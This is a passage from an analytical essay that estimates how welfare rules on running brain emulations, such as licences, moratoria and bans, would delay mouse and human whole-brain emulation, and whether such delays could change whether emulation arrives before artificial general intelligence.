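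Limits on running emulations would slow scanning and recording more for emulation projects than for brain mapping in general. Governments have begun to fund the mapping of parts of the mouse brain before any working emulation exists, because neuroscientists have other uses for the maps. The limits would be most likely to delay spending on extra measurements needed mainly for emulation.

Some people don't wait for careful validation. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon Systems plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, although its virtual fly falls well short of an emulation. Mineault reports that the amateur fly experiments prompted people to launch cryptocurrencies. A billion-dollar project would probably need more patient backers, who would ask harder questions.

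### Learning from exempt animals

Rules modelled on animal law would exempt worms and flies, so researchers could keep learning from them. This is the simplest reply to the objection, but the rules would cover the larval zebrafish, which is probably the most useful of the small animals. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ZAPBench* that it is the only vertebrate in which researchers can currently record activity throughout the brain at the level of single cells. The adult fly has a complete wiring map, but recordings of its brain activity are far less complete.

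Still, a rule that required permission only for painful experiments would hardly delay the zebrafish work, because many useful tests involve showing moving stripes or changes in light to the fish. A team could also emulate a larva too young for protection, though such a larva would have less behaviour to copy. The reply fails only if a rule bans all whole-brain zebrafish runs, or also covers worms and flies.

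### Testing one part at a time

Researchers can also learn a lot from parts of a brain. To find out how synapses change, for example, they can grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, and preserve samples after a minute, an hour and a day to see which molecules have changed. This could show a scanning team which receptors are worth labelling, without anyone running a brain model.

Neurons in a dish don't sleep, and they lack the hormones that would normally reach them unless researchers add them. A receptor that has a large effect in a dish might have little effect in a whole animal, or the other way round. Researchers can use these experiments to make a good list of things to measure, but not to determine which items they can safely drop.

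### Forecasting brain activity instead

The Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark (ZAPBench) scores brain models on how well they forecast the recorded activity of a real fish, so models can be compared without emulating anything.

Lueckmann and colleagues recorded a six-day-old larva for about two hours under nine visual conditions, including drifting stripes, flashes and darkness. Electrodes on its tail picked up its attempts to swim, and in some conditions the stripes moved in response. The recording covers 71,721 neurons, measured about every 0.9 seconds. A forecasting model receives either the last four measurements or the last 256, which cover nearly four minutes, and predicts the next 32, which cover about half a minute. Its score is the average difference between the predicted and recorded activity. The group held back part of the data from eight conditions for testing and used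 the ninth only for testing, to measure how well models predict activity in a condition they weren't trained on.

The group tried five kinds of model, none of which represented the fish's biology. The models mostly beat two crude methods, one that repeated each neuron's recent average and one that repeated its usual response to the same stimulus. But when the models were given four measurements, only 53 of 120 runs beat the second method at the end of the half-minute. With the longer history, a simple model that treated each neuron separately did about as well as models that could combine information from many neurons. Errors tended to be larger in the pallium, a region that probably plays a role in learning and memory.

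These forecasters are not emulations, because a model that ignores every connection between neurons can't have copied the brain's causal organisation. The functionalist argument therefore gives no reason to think such a model feels what the fish felt. Forecasting also needs much less computing than before. *Aster* (2026) describes an automated system that matched the best human-designed model at predicting a single step ahead, using 190 times less computing. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) presents software that also predicts the fish's behaviour. Researchers can use it to simulate stimulating chosen neurons, which may suggest experiments on real fish.

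A good forecast of neural activity doesn't show which biological details matter. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested this on a simulated zebrafish, whose mechanism they knew because it was programmed. They used an AI system to search for programs that could predict the activity of the fish's 36 neural units. On familiar stimuli, the best program had nearly ten times less error than standard forecasters. On a new stimulus it did much worse, and it relied on connections that didn't exist in the simulated fish.

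The three researchers then gave the search a wiring diagram that showed which connections existed but not how strong they were. This time the best program performed far better on the new stimulus. It also identified which connections excited their targets and which inhibited them, and roughly how strongly. This is encouraging for efforts to learn from a connectome and recordings without a full emulation. But the circuit was tiny, and the researchers could observe all of it without noise, which nobody can do in a real brain.

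They also found that the correct model can score badly. Without information about what the simulated fish was sensing, the true equations predicted its activity less well than repeating a recent average, because the activity they produced died away. ZAPBench could have a similar problem, since it includes the visual stimuli but not what the fish smelled or felt. A faithful emulation could therefore rank below a forecasting method that captures nothing about how the brain works.

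Adding wiring data should make ZAPBench more informative, but it also makes the benchmark less of a substitute for emulation. Entrants may submit any kind of model, including a biologically detailed one. Once the fish's own connectome is ready, the best entries may increasingly resemble emulations, which must be run to be scored. ZAPBench tests every overlapping half-minute in the reserved data, so by a rough count a full evaluation would take more than ten hours of simulated fish time. A rule on whole-brain runs should count scoring such an entry as running an emulation, even if the team calls it something else.

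The welfare risk would still be lower than in a long validation run. Each forecast lasts half a minute and starts afresh from recorded activity, so distress would have little time to build up. The stimuli are mostly mild, and the worst may be a 15-minute condition in which swimming has no effect, which researchers use to study how fish give up. A regulator could reasonably approve such tests quickly.

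### Keeping tissue for later

Preserving spare brains is an inexpensive precaution against an incomplete scan. A laboratory could preserve ten mouse brains, scan one, and keep the other nine until researchers learn from models what else to label. Cold storage might help the tissue keep responding to antibodies. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals, in which case the later brains wouldn't have to match the first exactly.

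This saves material but not much time, because staining and imaging the next brain can't begin until somebody knows what to look for. It also helps only with structure and molecules. If the team learns from the models that it recorded the wrong behaviour, it will need living animals again. The advantage is greater for human brains, because well-preserved ones are rare and a donor's brain can be stored for decades while the methods improve.

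### What only a whole-brain run can show

None of these substitutes can show whether an emulation learns normally over a long period. ZAPBench covers only half a minute at a time, and experiments in a dish can't show how changes in millions of synapses work together.

Behaviour in a body is a separate problem because errors can grow. If an embodied emulation turns slightly too far, it sees something different, which changes what it does next. In ZAPBench, a forecaster's mistakes don't carry over from one test to the next, because each test starts from real activity. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests of emulations to go beyond predicting activity and include embodied behaviour and responses to controlled interventions, such as switching neurons off.

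The interactions between regions of a mammal's brain are probably hardest to replace. Worms, flies and fish have no layered neocortex like a mouse's, so even an excellent fish emulation can't show how a mouse's cortex, thalamus and hippocampus work together. Recordings don't show this either. The Sensorium competition, which scores predictions of activity in the mouse's visual cortex, covers less than 0.1% of the neurons in the brain, according to Lueckmann and colleagues. Researchers could run two or three regions together, but each region they add brings the model closer to a whole mouse brain.

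Most of these gaps would delay a human scan more than the first mouse scan. A team can plan a mouse scan using what it has learned from small animals and cultured neurons, and accept that it may have to scan another mouse. Nobody should spend about $100 billion on a human scan before a mouse emulation has shown that the approach works in a mammal. A ban on running mouse emulations might therefore barely delay the first mouse map but delay a human one for as long as the ban lasted.

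### Which rules would cause the most indirect delay?

The table gives a judgement of how much each rule would slow scanning and recording by limiting what researchers learn from running emulations. It leaves out delays to the runs themselves.

| Rule | Data for a mouse emulation | Data for a human emulation |
|---|---|---|
| European animal law extended to emulations | small | small to moderate |
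| Licences for all species | small if one licence covers many runs | moderate |
| Moratorium that exempts worms and flies | moderate | large |
| Moratorium on all whole-brain runs | large | large |

Extending animal law to emulations would hinder the first mouse scan little, because fly work could continue freely, most zebrafish tests could get permission, and funders could still expect to use the scan. A moratorium that exempted only worms and flies would be worse for funders. A company that couldn't legally run a mouse emulation would have little reason to fund the scan, however well fly emulation worked, though a public funder might still pay for it for other reasons.

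Licensing could slow scanning or have little effect on it, depending on what each licence covers. Under a five-year licence for a whole programme, researchers could run an emulation, find that it needed another protein label, and start planning the new scan the next day. If they needed fresh approval after every failure, microscopists would get each new finding months late, even if the regulator never refused a run.

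## How long would the delay be?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long welfare restrictions would delay brain emulation. We can calculate a rough one from a short formula, some old probabilities and a few assumptions that readers can change.

### The formula

Sandberg's 2014 model dates human emulation by the last of three technologies to arrive. A real team would then still have to test the finished emulation, which gives:

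arrival = max(hardware, scanning, neuroscience) + final validation

"Max" means the latest of the three dates. Neuroscience includes the fitting and debugging that most of the proposed rules would restrict.

Suppose a rule delays neuroscience by D years. If neuroscience would have been the last stage to finish, brain emulation also arrives D years later. If neuroscience would have finished S years before the last stage, brain emulation is delayed only by the part of D that exceeds S.

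Nobody knows which technology will be last, so the useful figure is an average over the possibilities. If p is the probability that neuroscience is last and D is the delay to neuroscience, the expected delay to emulation is at least p × D, because emulation arrives D later when neuroscience is last. It is at most D, because delaying one technology by D cannot delay emulation by more than D.

Final validation has no slack, so every month added to it delays arrival by a month. A rule that delayed neuroscience by two years and final validation by one would delay arrival by between 2p + 1 and 3 years on average.

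### Using the 2014 probabilities

In the scenarios where emulation arrived at all, neuroscience was the last requirement to be met in 35% when Sandberg used newer computing data and 51% when he used older data. A two-year delay in neuroscience would therefore postpone emulation by an average of at least 0.7 years with the newer data or about 1.0 years with the older data, and by at most two years with either.

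Given these probabilities, the answer is probably near the bottom of the range. The dates in the model are spread over decades, so neuroscience is seldom ready only a few months before the last technology. Suppose, for illustration, that whenever neuroscience isn't last, its slack is equally likely to be anything from zero to 20 years. Only one in ten of those scenarios would have less than two years of slack, and in those, emulation would arrive a year later on average. That would add less than a month to the 0.7 years.

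Slack absorbs a smaller share of a long delay. Under the same assumption, a 20-year delay in neuroscience would use up the slack in every scenario and set emulation back by 13.5 years on average. That is about two thirds of the initial delay, compared with a little over a third for a two-year delay.

Sandberg called his probabilities "highly model-dependent", and they are now old. In many of his scenarios, hardware is the last requirement to be met, but the hardware for a simple human-sized model already exists. If we drop those scenarios and keep the ratio between the other two kinds, neuroscience comes last in 81% of cases with the newer data and 75% with the older. If neuroscience is delayed by two years, the minimum expected delay to emulation then rises to about 1.6 or 1.5 years. This estimate is crude because some of the dropped scenarios need far more detailed models, for which hardware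 could still be last.

The data shortage that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is another reason to raise the neuroscience share. But part of that shortage is in recordings, which a rule on running emulations wouldn't affect. If a two-year ban took effect while a team was still waiting for recordings, it might delay neuroscience by much less than two years, or not at all. D is therefore the delay in finishing the whole neuroscience branch, which can be shorter than the ban.

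Restrictions might also delay scanning, if teams wait for results from emulations before deciding what to scan. If scanning and neuroscience were both delayed by two years, emulation would arrive two years later whenever either was the last to finish. With the original probabilities, that raises the minimum to 0.9 or 1.4 years.

### Illustration: licences for a mouse emulation

Suppose a team needs a licence to run a mouse emulation, and the authority decides within the European Union's deadline for animal experiments, which is eight weeks, or eleven for a complex project. If one licence covers the whole programme, the team can apply while it is still scanning the brain. Scanning a mouse brain takes years, so the licence would arrive long before the team needed it and cause no delay.

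The delay is longer if the authority requires a new application before each round of tests. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, suggests two months as an optimistic length for one cycle of testing, rebuilding and trying again. That figure is a guess, and the memo was written with help from the AI model Claude, which wrote most of the appendices, so its numbers are less reliable than those in a reviewed paper. If we use two months for illustration, three rounds would take six months, not counting any wait for approval.

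| Arrangement | Time spent waiting | Time for three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One licence, obtained during scanning | none | 6 months |
| Three approvals, the first obtained during scanning | 16–22 weeks | about 10–11 months |
| Three approvals, all after scanning | 24–33 weeks | about 11½–13½ months |

Authorities may miss the deadline. The European Animal Research Association (EARA), which campaigns for animal research, surveyed German research institutions in 2019. According to EARA's *Animal research under threat in Germany*, two thirds of respondents did not get an answer within the statutory period, and authorities took 65 days on average just to acknowledge an application. Institutions with complaints had more reason to take part, so these results may exaggerate the problem. But if each application took 65 days to acknowledge and another eight weeks to decide, three consecutive applications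 would take about a year.

A regulator could remove most of this delay. The eight-week limit applies to authorising a project, and the directive lets each country set its own conditions for amending one. A country could promise an answer on amendments within a week, though it couldn't skip the evaluation if a change might harm the animal. Three rounds would then involve at most three weeks of waiting after the first licence. While waiting, the team could prepare tissue or record from more mice, but it couldn't usefully write its next application in advance because it wouldn't yet know what had gone wrong.

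If these rounds come at the end of a mouse project, they delay the mouse emulation by the full waiting time. The effect on a human emulation decades later could be smaller. If 33 weeks of waiting delayed neuroscience by 33 weeks, the expected delay would be at least about 12 weeks, given the 35% probability.

### Illustration: a ban until safeguards exist

Suppose governments ban running whole-brain emulations of mammals until they agree on safeguards, but allow emulations of worms, flies and fish. The ban would delay the first mouse emulation only if governments were still negotiating when it was ready to run.

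A 38-month pause on US funding for virus research gives some idea of how long such an agreement might take. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function studies, which make viruses such as bird flu more contagious or deadly. Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on ‘gain-of-function’ studies* says the decision followed safety incidents at federal laboratories and was meant to be temporary. The pause affected 21 publicly funded projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) says it ended on 19 December 2017, when the US health department issued a framework for reviewing such research.

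If governments took the same 38 months over emulations and began in January 2027, they would finish in early 2030, and a mouse emulation ready to run in 2032 would not be delayed. If they began only when the emulation was ready, it would be delayed by the full 38 months, or by 26 months if they began a year earlier. A ban announced early might therefore delay research less than one improvised after somebody announces a conscious mouse emulation.

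Safeguards for emulation could easily take longer to write than the virus rules did, because officials knew what the virus rules had to prevent, but there is no agreed test for whether an emulation is suffering. Three years seems achievable if "safeguards" means procedures, such as monitoring for signs of distress and pausing the emulation when they appear, but the ban might never end if it means proof that the emulation feels nothing.

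The ban would also need an exemption for short supervised runs. Researchers could use fish for the early work on a distress monitor, but they would eventually have to test it on a running mouse emulation.

The virus pause covered only federal funding for one kind of experiment, so it is also a weak guide to how long governments would take to agree on a worldwide ban. Hardly any company would have a mouse emulation to lose, which might let governments agree within a year or lead them to neglect the issue for a decade.

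Any delay to mouse emulation would probably delay human emulation by the same amount, because few funders would pay for a human scan before a mouse emulation worked. Human emulation could then be delayed again while governments agreed on safeguards for emulated people. Governments could avoid this second delay by starting those negotiations before the ones on mouse emulation ended.

### Illustration: a moratorium until 2050

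The delay from Metzinger's proposed moratorium depends on when emulations would otherwise have arrived. The table below uses dates from the range of Schons's forecast: 2035 or 2045 for a mouse emulation, and 2048, 2068 or 2098 for a human one.

The table is based on three assumptions: the moratorium stops runs of whole-brain mouse and human emulations, the methods learned from smaller animals are ready on time, and fitting, debugging and validation take up the last three years of each project. Human runs can't begin until a mouse emulation has succeeded.

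In the "scanning continues" column, teams collect all their mouse and human data on the original schedule and start running mouse emulations in 2050. In the "scanning waits" column, nobody pays for a mouse scan until the moratorium ends. The scan then takes five years, and the human emulation follows the mouse emulation after the same interval as in the original forecast.

| Emulation | Arrival without a moratorium | Delay if scanning continues | Delay if scanning waits |
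|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 2035 | 18 years | 23 years |
| Mouse | 2045 | 8 years | 13 years |
| Human | 2048, after a mouse in 2035 | 8 years | 23 years |
| Human | 2068, after a mouse in 2045 | none | 13 years |
| Human | 2098, after a mouse in 2045 | none | 13 years |

In the first human row, the team would have had its data by 2045 and finished in 2048 without a moratorium. With one, the human runs begin when the mouse emulation succeeds in 2053, and the human emulation is ready in 2056, eight years late. If scanning has to wait, the mouse emulation arrives in 2058 and the human one 13 years after that, in 2071.

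The estimates of zero delay are too optimistic. They hold only if somebody pays for a human scan, and decides what to measure, with little or no experience of running a mouse emulation. With a human emulation due in 2068, the moratorium would cut the time for learning from a working mouse emulation from 23 years to 15. That might be enough, but if the human scan depended on later discoveries, some of the eight-year delay to the mouse emulation would carry over to the human one.

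Sandberg's older model also suggests that most human emulations would come after the moratorium expired. In his main run, only 2.4% of the successful scenarios reached human emulation before 2040, and 25% before 2053. How much the moratorium would delay a late human emulation therefore depends mostly on whether research on smaller brains and data collection continue in the meantime.

Moving the end date to 2060 would add ten years to both mouse delays, but a human emulation due in 2068 could still arrive on time if scanning continued, because the mouse emulation would succeed in 2063, two years before the human runs were due to start. Better computers and fitting software developed during the long wait might also shorten the final stage. If they cut it from three years to one, the mouse emulation would arrive two years sooner.

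### When everything else speeds up

A few months of paperwork hardly matters to a project that takes decades. The same delay would matter much more if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI built from scratch that matches people across most cognitive work, took over the analysis and planned the experiments. The LessWrong memo estimates how quickly human emulation could then follow.

The research begins with "functionalization", working out the rules by which neurons process signals and change over time. This takes 3 to 12 months because researchers need to grow one batch of neurons in dishes to supply data for the rules and another to test them, and each batch takes 1 to 3 months to mature. Finishing in about 3 months also requires molecular simulations good enough to replace most of the experiments. Validating a mouse emulation then takes 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain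 takes another 2 to 4.

The memo describes these steps as largely serial, because the mouse tests mean little before functionalization has produced some results, and nobody should commit to a human scan until the mouse emulation works. According to the memo, the steps would take about six months in total if nearly everything succeeds the first time, and could easily take more than twelve. It also describes mouse scanning as off the critical path, which is consistent if technicians scan the mouse while others grow neurons, though the mouse emulation can't be validated until both have finished.

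Even twelve months looks optimistic for scanning a human brain. Finishing in that time would take about 16,000 microscopes by the memo's own estimate, and nobody yet makes microscopes of that kind in such numbers. Finishing in two to four months would take 48,000 to 96,000. Factories could start building them during functionalization, but somebody would have to order them before the mouse results were in. The schedule is still useful for showing what happens to a fixed delay when the work around it takes less time.

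The memo does not cover the moral status of emulations, so its schedule includes no time for welfare reviews. The table adds restrictions from the earlier illustrations and shows their share of the total time if none of the waiting overlapped with other work. The ten-year figure represents a project at roughly today's pace.

| Time for the work itself | Three approvals of 11 weeks each | A 38-month ban |
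|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6% | 24% |
| 12 months | 39% | 76% |
| 6 months | 56% | 86% |

The number of months lost could rise too. When scanning takes years, a team can get a licence in that time without delaying the work. If functionalization took twelve months, the team could still get one in time. If it took three, an eleven-week decision would only just fit, and an authority as slow as those in EARA's survey would delay the mouse tests by about a month.

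A limit on whole-brain runs would affect only part of this schedule. It would not cover neurons in a dish, simulations of single synapses, or the human scan. It would apply directly to the two to four months of mouse tests and to running the human emulation afterwards, which has no separate time in the memo's schedule. The author also thinks a cautious team might test other species, such as monkeys, before a person. Under a rule modelled on European animal law, those tests would need another application, judged by stricter standards.

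Regulators could use advanced AI as well. If it let them assess an application in a day, three approvals would add little delay even to a six-month project. But part of the time any review takes is for people to argue about whether the harm is justified, and many of them wouldn't want to leave that argument to a machine. An agreement between governments would be even harder to speed up.

### The assumptions that matter most

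When a rule starts can matter more than how long it lasts. A 38-month ban can cause a delay of anywhere from zero to 38 months, depending on how long before the first mouse run governments start work on safeguards. By comparison, raising the neuroscience share from 35% to 81% adds less than a year to the minimum time lost from a two-year delay.

For a moratorium, the largest uncertainty is whether anyone will pay for data that nobody is allowed to use yet. With the early forecasts, the human delay is 8 years if someone does and 23 if no one does. Public funders might pay for the mouse scan anyway, but the 8-year figure also requires a very patient sponsor for the human scan.

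The number of test rounds affects the delay only if each round needs its own approval. The memo predicts at least one or two repeats after a failed mouse test, and possibly more. For a brain that nobody has emulated before, ten rounds seems quite possible. Ten approvals would take 80 to 110 weeks, or roughly one and a half to two years. A single licence for the whole programme would add the same delay however many rounds the team needed.

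All of these estimates also assume that the leading team can't avoid the rule. The field is so small that a rule in one country could stop much of it or miss it almost entirely. If the team could take its data to a country without the rule, the delay would be the time needed to move the people and find computers there. That might be a year, even if the ban at home lasted until 2050.

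## Could such a delay decide whether emulations arrive before artificial general intelligence?

Some people want a working human emulation to exist before anyone builds AGI. A delay of a few years would matter a lot to them, but only if the two dates are close enough for the delay to change which comes first.

### Why some people want emulations first

In May 2023, thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire to discuss, among other things, whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), they thought this might be worth trying because AI built from scratch may not share human values, while software based directly on a human brain should have them from the start. The plan would work only if AGI wasn't coming very soon, more effort could bring emulation forward, and hurrying didn't create other risks or ethical problems.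 One speaker, Lisa Thiergart, warned about regulatory and moral bottlenecks, which could include welfare rules.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes three ways to use an emulation. People could copy a few trusted individuals and have the copies help during the critical period around AGI. They could improve one copy step by step until it was far more capable than any person, hoping its values would stay human. Or they could study an emulation as a working example of human values and use what they learned to train other AI.

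According to the memo, none of these is likely to help much. It estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a common type of AI chip, and run at most about five times as fast as a living person. An hour of its thinking would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's time. That cost rules out emulations as a general workforce but matters less for a handful in positions of trust.

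The memo raises more serious doubts about whether anyone could trust an emulation. Drugs, stress and lack of sleep change how people learn and feel. If the rules for how its synapses change were slightly wrong, an emulation might resemble its donor after long-term drug use, or be "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy might stop being trustworthy in circumstances that no human has faced. Researchers could check for these problems only by running the emulation for a long time in many situations, and most of the proposed welfare rules would restrict such runs. Anyone who wants emulations because they would be trustworthy can't skip this stage to save time.

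Foresight Institute also mentions a concern that the neuroscience behind emulation might help AI developers without making AI any safer. Researchers will probably understand some of how the brain learns long before they can copy a whole brain, and an AI company could use that knowledge immediately. If so, faster emulation research could bring forward both emulations and artificial general intelligence without changing which arrives first.

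### When forecasters expect AGI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives some of the earliest dates. In their November post *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly that an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. This is narrower than AGI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is closer to AGI, will arrive before 2028.

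Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Outsiders can't properly check these estimates, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

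The group's forecasts also change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again. Until November, the group's most bullish member gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Three revisions in the same direction suggest that the earlier forecasts put these dates too late, but they are also a reason not to rely heavily on the latest forecast.

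Other forecasters expect AGI later. In July 2026, forecasts on the site Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. In a 2023 survey of 1,714 AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047.

The survey's definition is demanding because it requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers are also three years old, and AI has advanced quickly since then, so 2047 now looks like a late estimate.

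### When a welfare rule could change the order

Schons's optimistic date for human emulation is the late 2040s. AGI would arrive about 20 years earlier if it came in 2028, and about 16 years earlier if it came in 2032. Under these forecasts, AGI comes first with or without welfare rules. Dropping the proposed rules wouldn't speed up emulation, because nobody has adopted them yet.

Some people at the 2023 workshop hoped to go much faster. Robert McIntyre of Nectome suggested that uploading a human brain might be possible within five years, by 2028, with a scan that took a year and cost less than $100 million. Nobody seems to have mapped even a whole mouse brain yet. David Dalrymple presented a plan for a world in which AGI was ten years away, which the organiser of a later discussion, *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, called "huge if true". If the plan had taken the full ten years,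 it would have produced an emulation in 2033, about when Metaculus forecasters expect AGI and several years after the AI Futures Project does.

A human emulation finished in 2048 would arrive a year after AGI if AGI came in 2047, the survey's date, but two years before it if AGI came in 2050. In the second case, three separate approvals of 11 weeks each would use up less than eight months of the emulation's lead. A 38-month ban that delayed the project by its full length would move emulation to 2051, after AGI. Metzinger's moratorium would move it to 2056 if scanning continued during the moratorium, or to 2071 if it didn't.

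A delay of several years could therefore change the order, but this example combines an optimistic emulation date with a late AGI date. If human emulation would arrive in 2068 without any rule, AGI in 2050 would already come first by 18 years. In general, a rule changes the order only if AGI arrives after emulation would have been ready but before the delayed date. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that researchers tend to expect AGI to arrive by another route first, and the evidence from 2026 strengthens that view.

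The arrival dates of emulations and AGI may also depend on each other. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, starts from the argument that companies can't keep increasing their spending on AI at the recent rate. He thinks that if clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion don't produce AGI, progress may depend on new ideas, some of them from the human brain. He therefore recommends working on emulation now as a hedge.

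If Koene is right, emulation is most likely to arrive first when AI developers are stuck, which is also when emulation research would help them most. A welfare rule might then delay both technologies. It would probably delay emulation more, since most of the proposed rules would allow a model of one brain circuit, and an AI company could borrow a learning method from such a model.

### Building emulations during a halt

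Even a few months' delay could matter if governments halted AI development and researchers built emulations during the halt. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats this as the most favourable case for investing in emulation. The fast build it describes relies on AGI to analyse the data, so AGI would arrive before emulations. The delay could still affect whether emulations arrive before the more powerful AI that companies would build once the halt collapsed.

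The memo assumes that the halt has the same chance of collapsing in every month. If that chance is h and the emulation takes T months to build, the halt outlasts the build with this probability:

P = e<sup>−hT</sup>

If the build takes 12 months and the halt's risk of collapse is 1/12 a month, P is e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 37%. Halts would last a year on average, but fewer than half would last a full year because a few very long ones raise the average. Half would collapse within about eight months.

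If welfare approvals add three months, the halt must last 15 months, and P falls to e<sup>−1.25</sup>, or about 29%. The table applies the same formula to other halts and to waits from the earlier illustrations, on the assumption that none of the waiting overlaps with other work.

| Average length of the halt | No wait | 3-month wait | Three approvals of 11 weeks each | 38-month ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
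| 6 months | 14% | 8% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 1 year | 37% | 29% | 20% | 2% |
| 3 years | 72% | 66% | 58% | 25% |
| 10 years | 90% | 88% | 85% | 66% |

A three-month wait lowers the chance of success by the most percentage points when the halt lasts about as long on average as the build. The wait makes less difference if the halt is much shorter, because emulations would probably fail anyway, or much longer, because they would probably succeed anyway. A slower build makes success less likely, but the wait still reduces the chance by the same proportion. If the build took 24 months and the halt lasted a year on average, three more months would lower the chance from 13.5% to 10.5%, a fall of 22%, the same as with the 12-month build.

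Welfare rules in force before AGI would matter less. The memo's guess is that all the emulation research done before AGI would shorten the later work of building an emulation by only half a month if AGI is three years away, or by three months if it is 20 years away. Even a rule that stopped the whole field until an AGI three years away would reduce the 37% chance to about 35%.

### How far to trust the model

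The fixed monthly risk is a simplification, because an international agreement might be weakest in its first months or when a new government takes office. If the risk halved after the first year, a three-month wait at the end would reduce the 37% to 32% instead of 29%. If the agreement had a fixed expiry date, the wait would ruin the project if it pushed completion past that date, and would otherwise make no difference.

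The model also leaves out how the emulation work might affect the halt. Governments might extend the halt if a trustworthy emulation seemed close. But evidence that a laboratory had made an emulated person suffer could turn the public against the project, so skipping welfare checks to save three months might delay the project by more than that.

The 12-month build is a bigger problem because it needs AI that an early halt would prevent anyone from building. Lifland and colleagues call for an urgent pause because they don't think companies are ready to build a superhuman AI researcher safely. If development stopped before such an AI existed, emulation teams might have to work at closer to today's pace. If the build then took 20 years and the halt lasted ten years on average, the halt would have a 13.5% chance of outlasting the build. Three approvals of 11 weeks each would lower this only to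 12.7%.

Governments able to maintain a worldwide halt could probably also arrange welfare approvals in advance. A committee could agree on limits for the mouse tests while researchers were still working out how neurons behave, and on limits for running the human emulation while technicians scanned the brain. If the committee finished on time, the welfare rules would add no delay.

Governments that halted AI partly to let researchers build emulations seem likely to settle the welfare rules for emulations when they agree to the halt. They would have to plan for emulation anyway, because a single human emulation would need a computing cluster large enough to attract the enforcers' attention. The same agreement could exempt emulations from the limits on AI and set their welfare conditions. If the negotiators hadn't thought about emulations, a laboratory might have to ask for both the exemption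 and the welfare approval after the halt had begun. Governments cautious enough to stop AI might also be unusually cautious about creating digital people.

The memo gives only a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all and, if they would be, a 10% chance that international politics would allow a halt. The chance of both is therefore 1%. In the 12-month example, a three-month wait prevents emulations from arriving in time in about 8% of cases where both hold, or roughly one in 1,200 cases overall. If a halt were five times as likely, the overall chance would be about one in 250.
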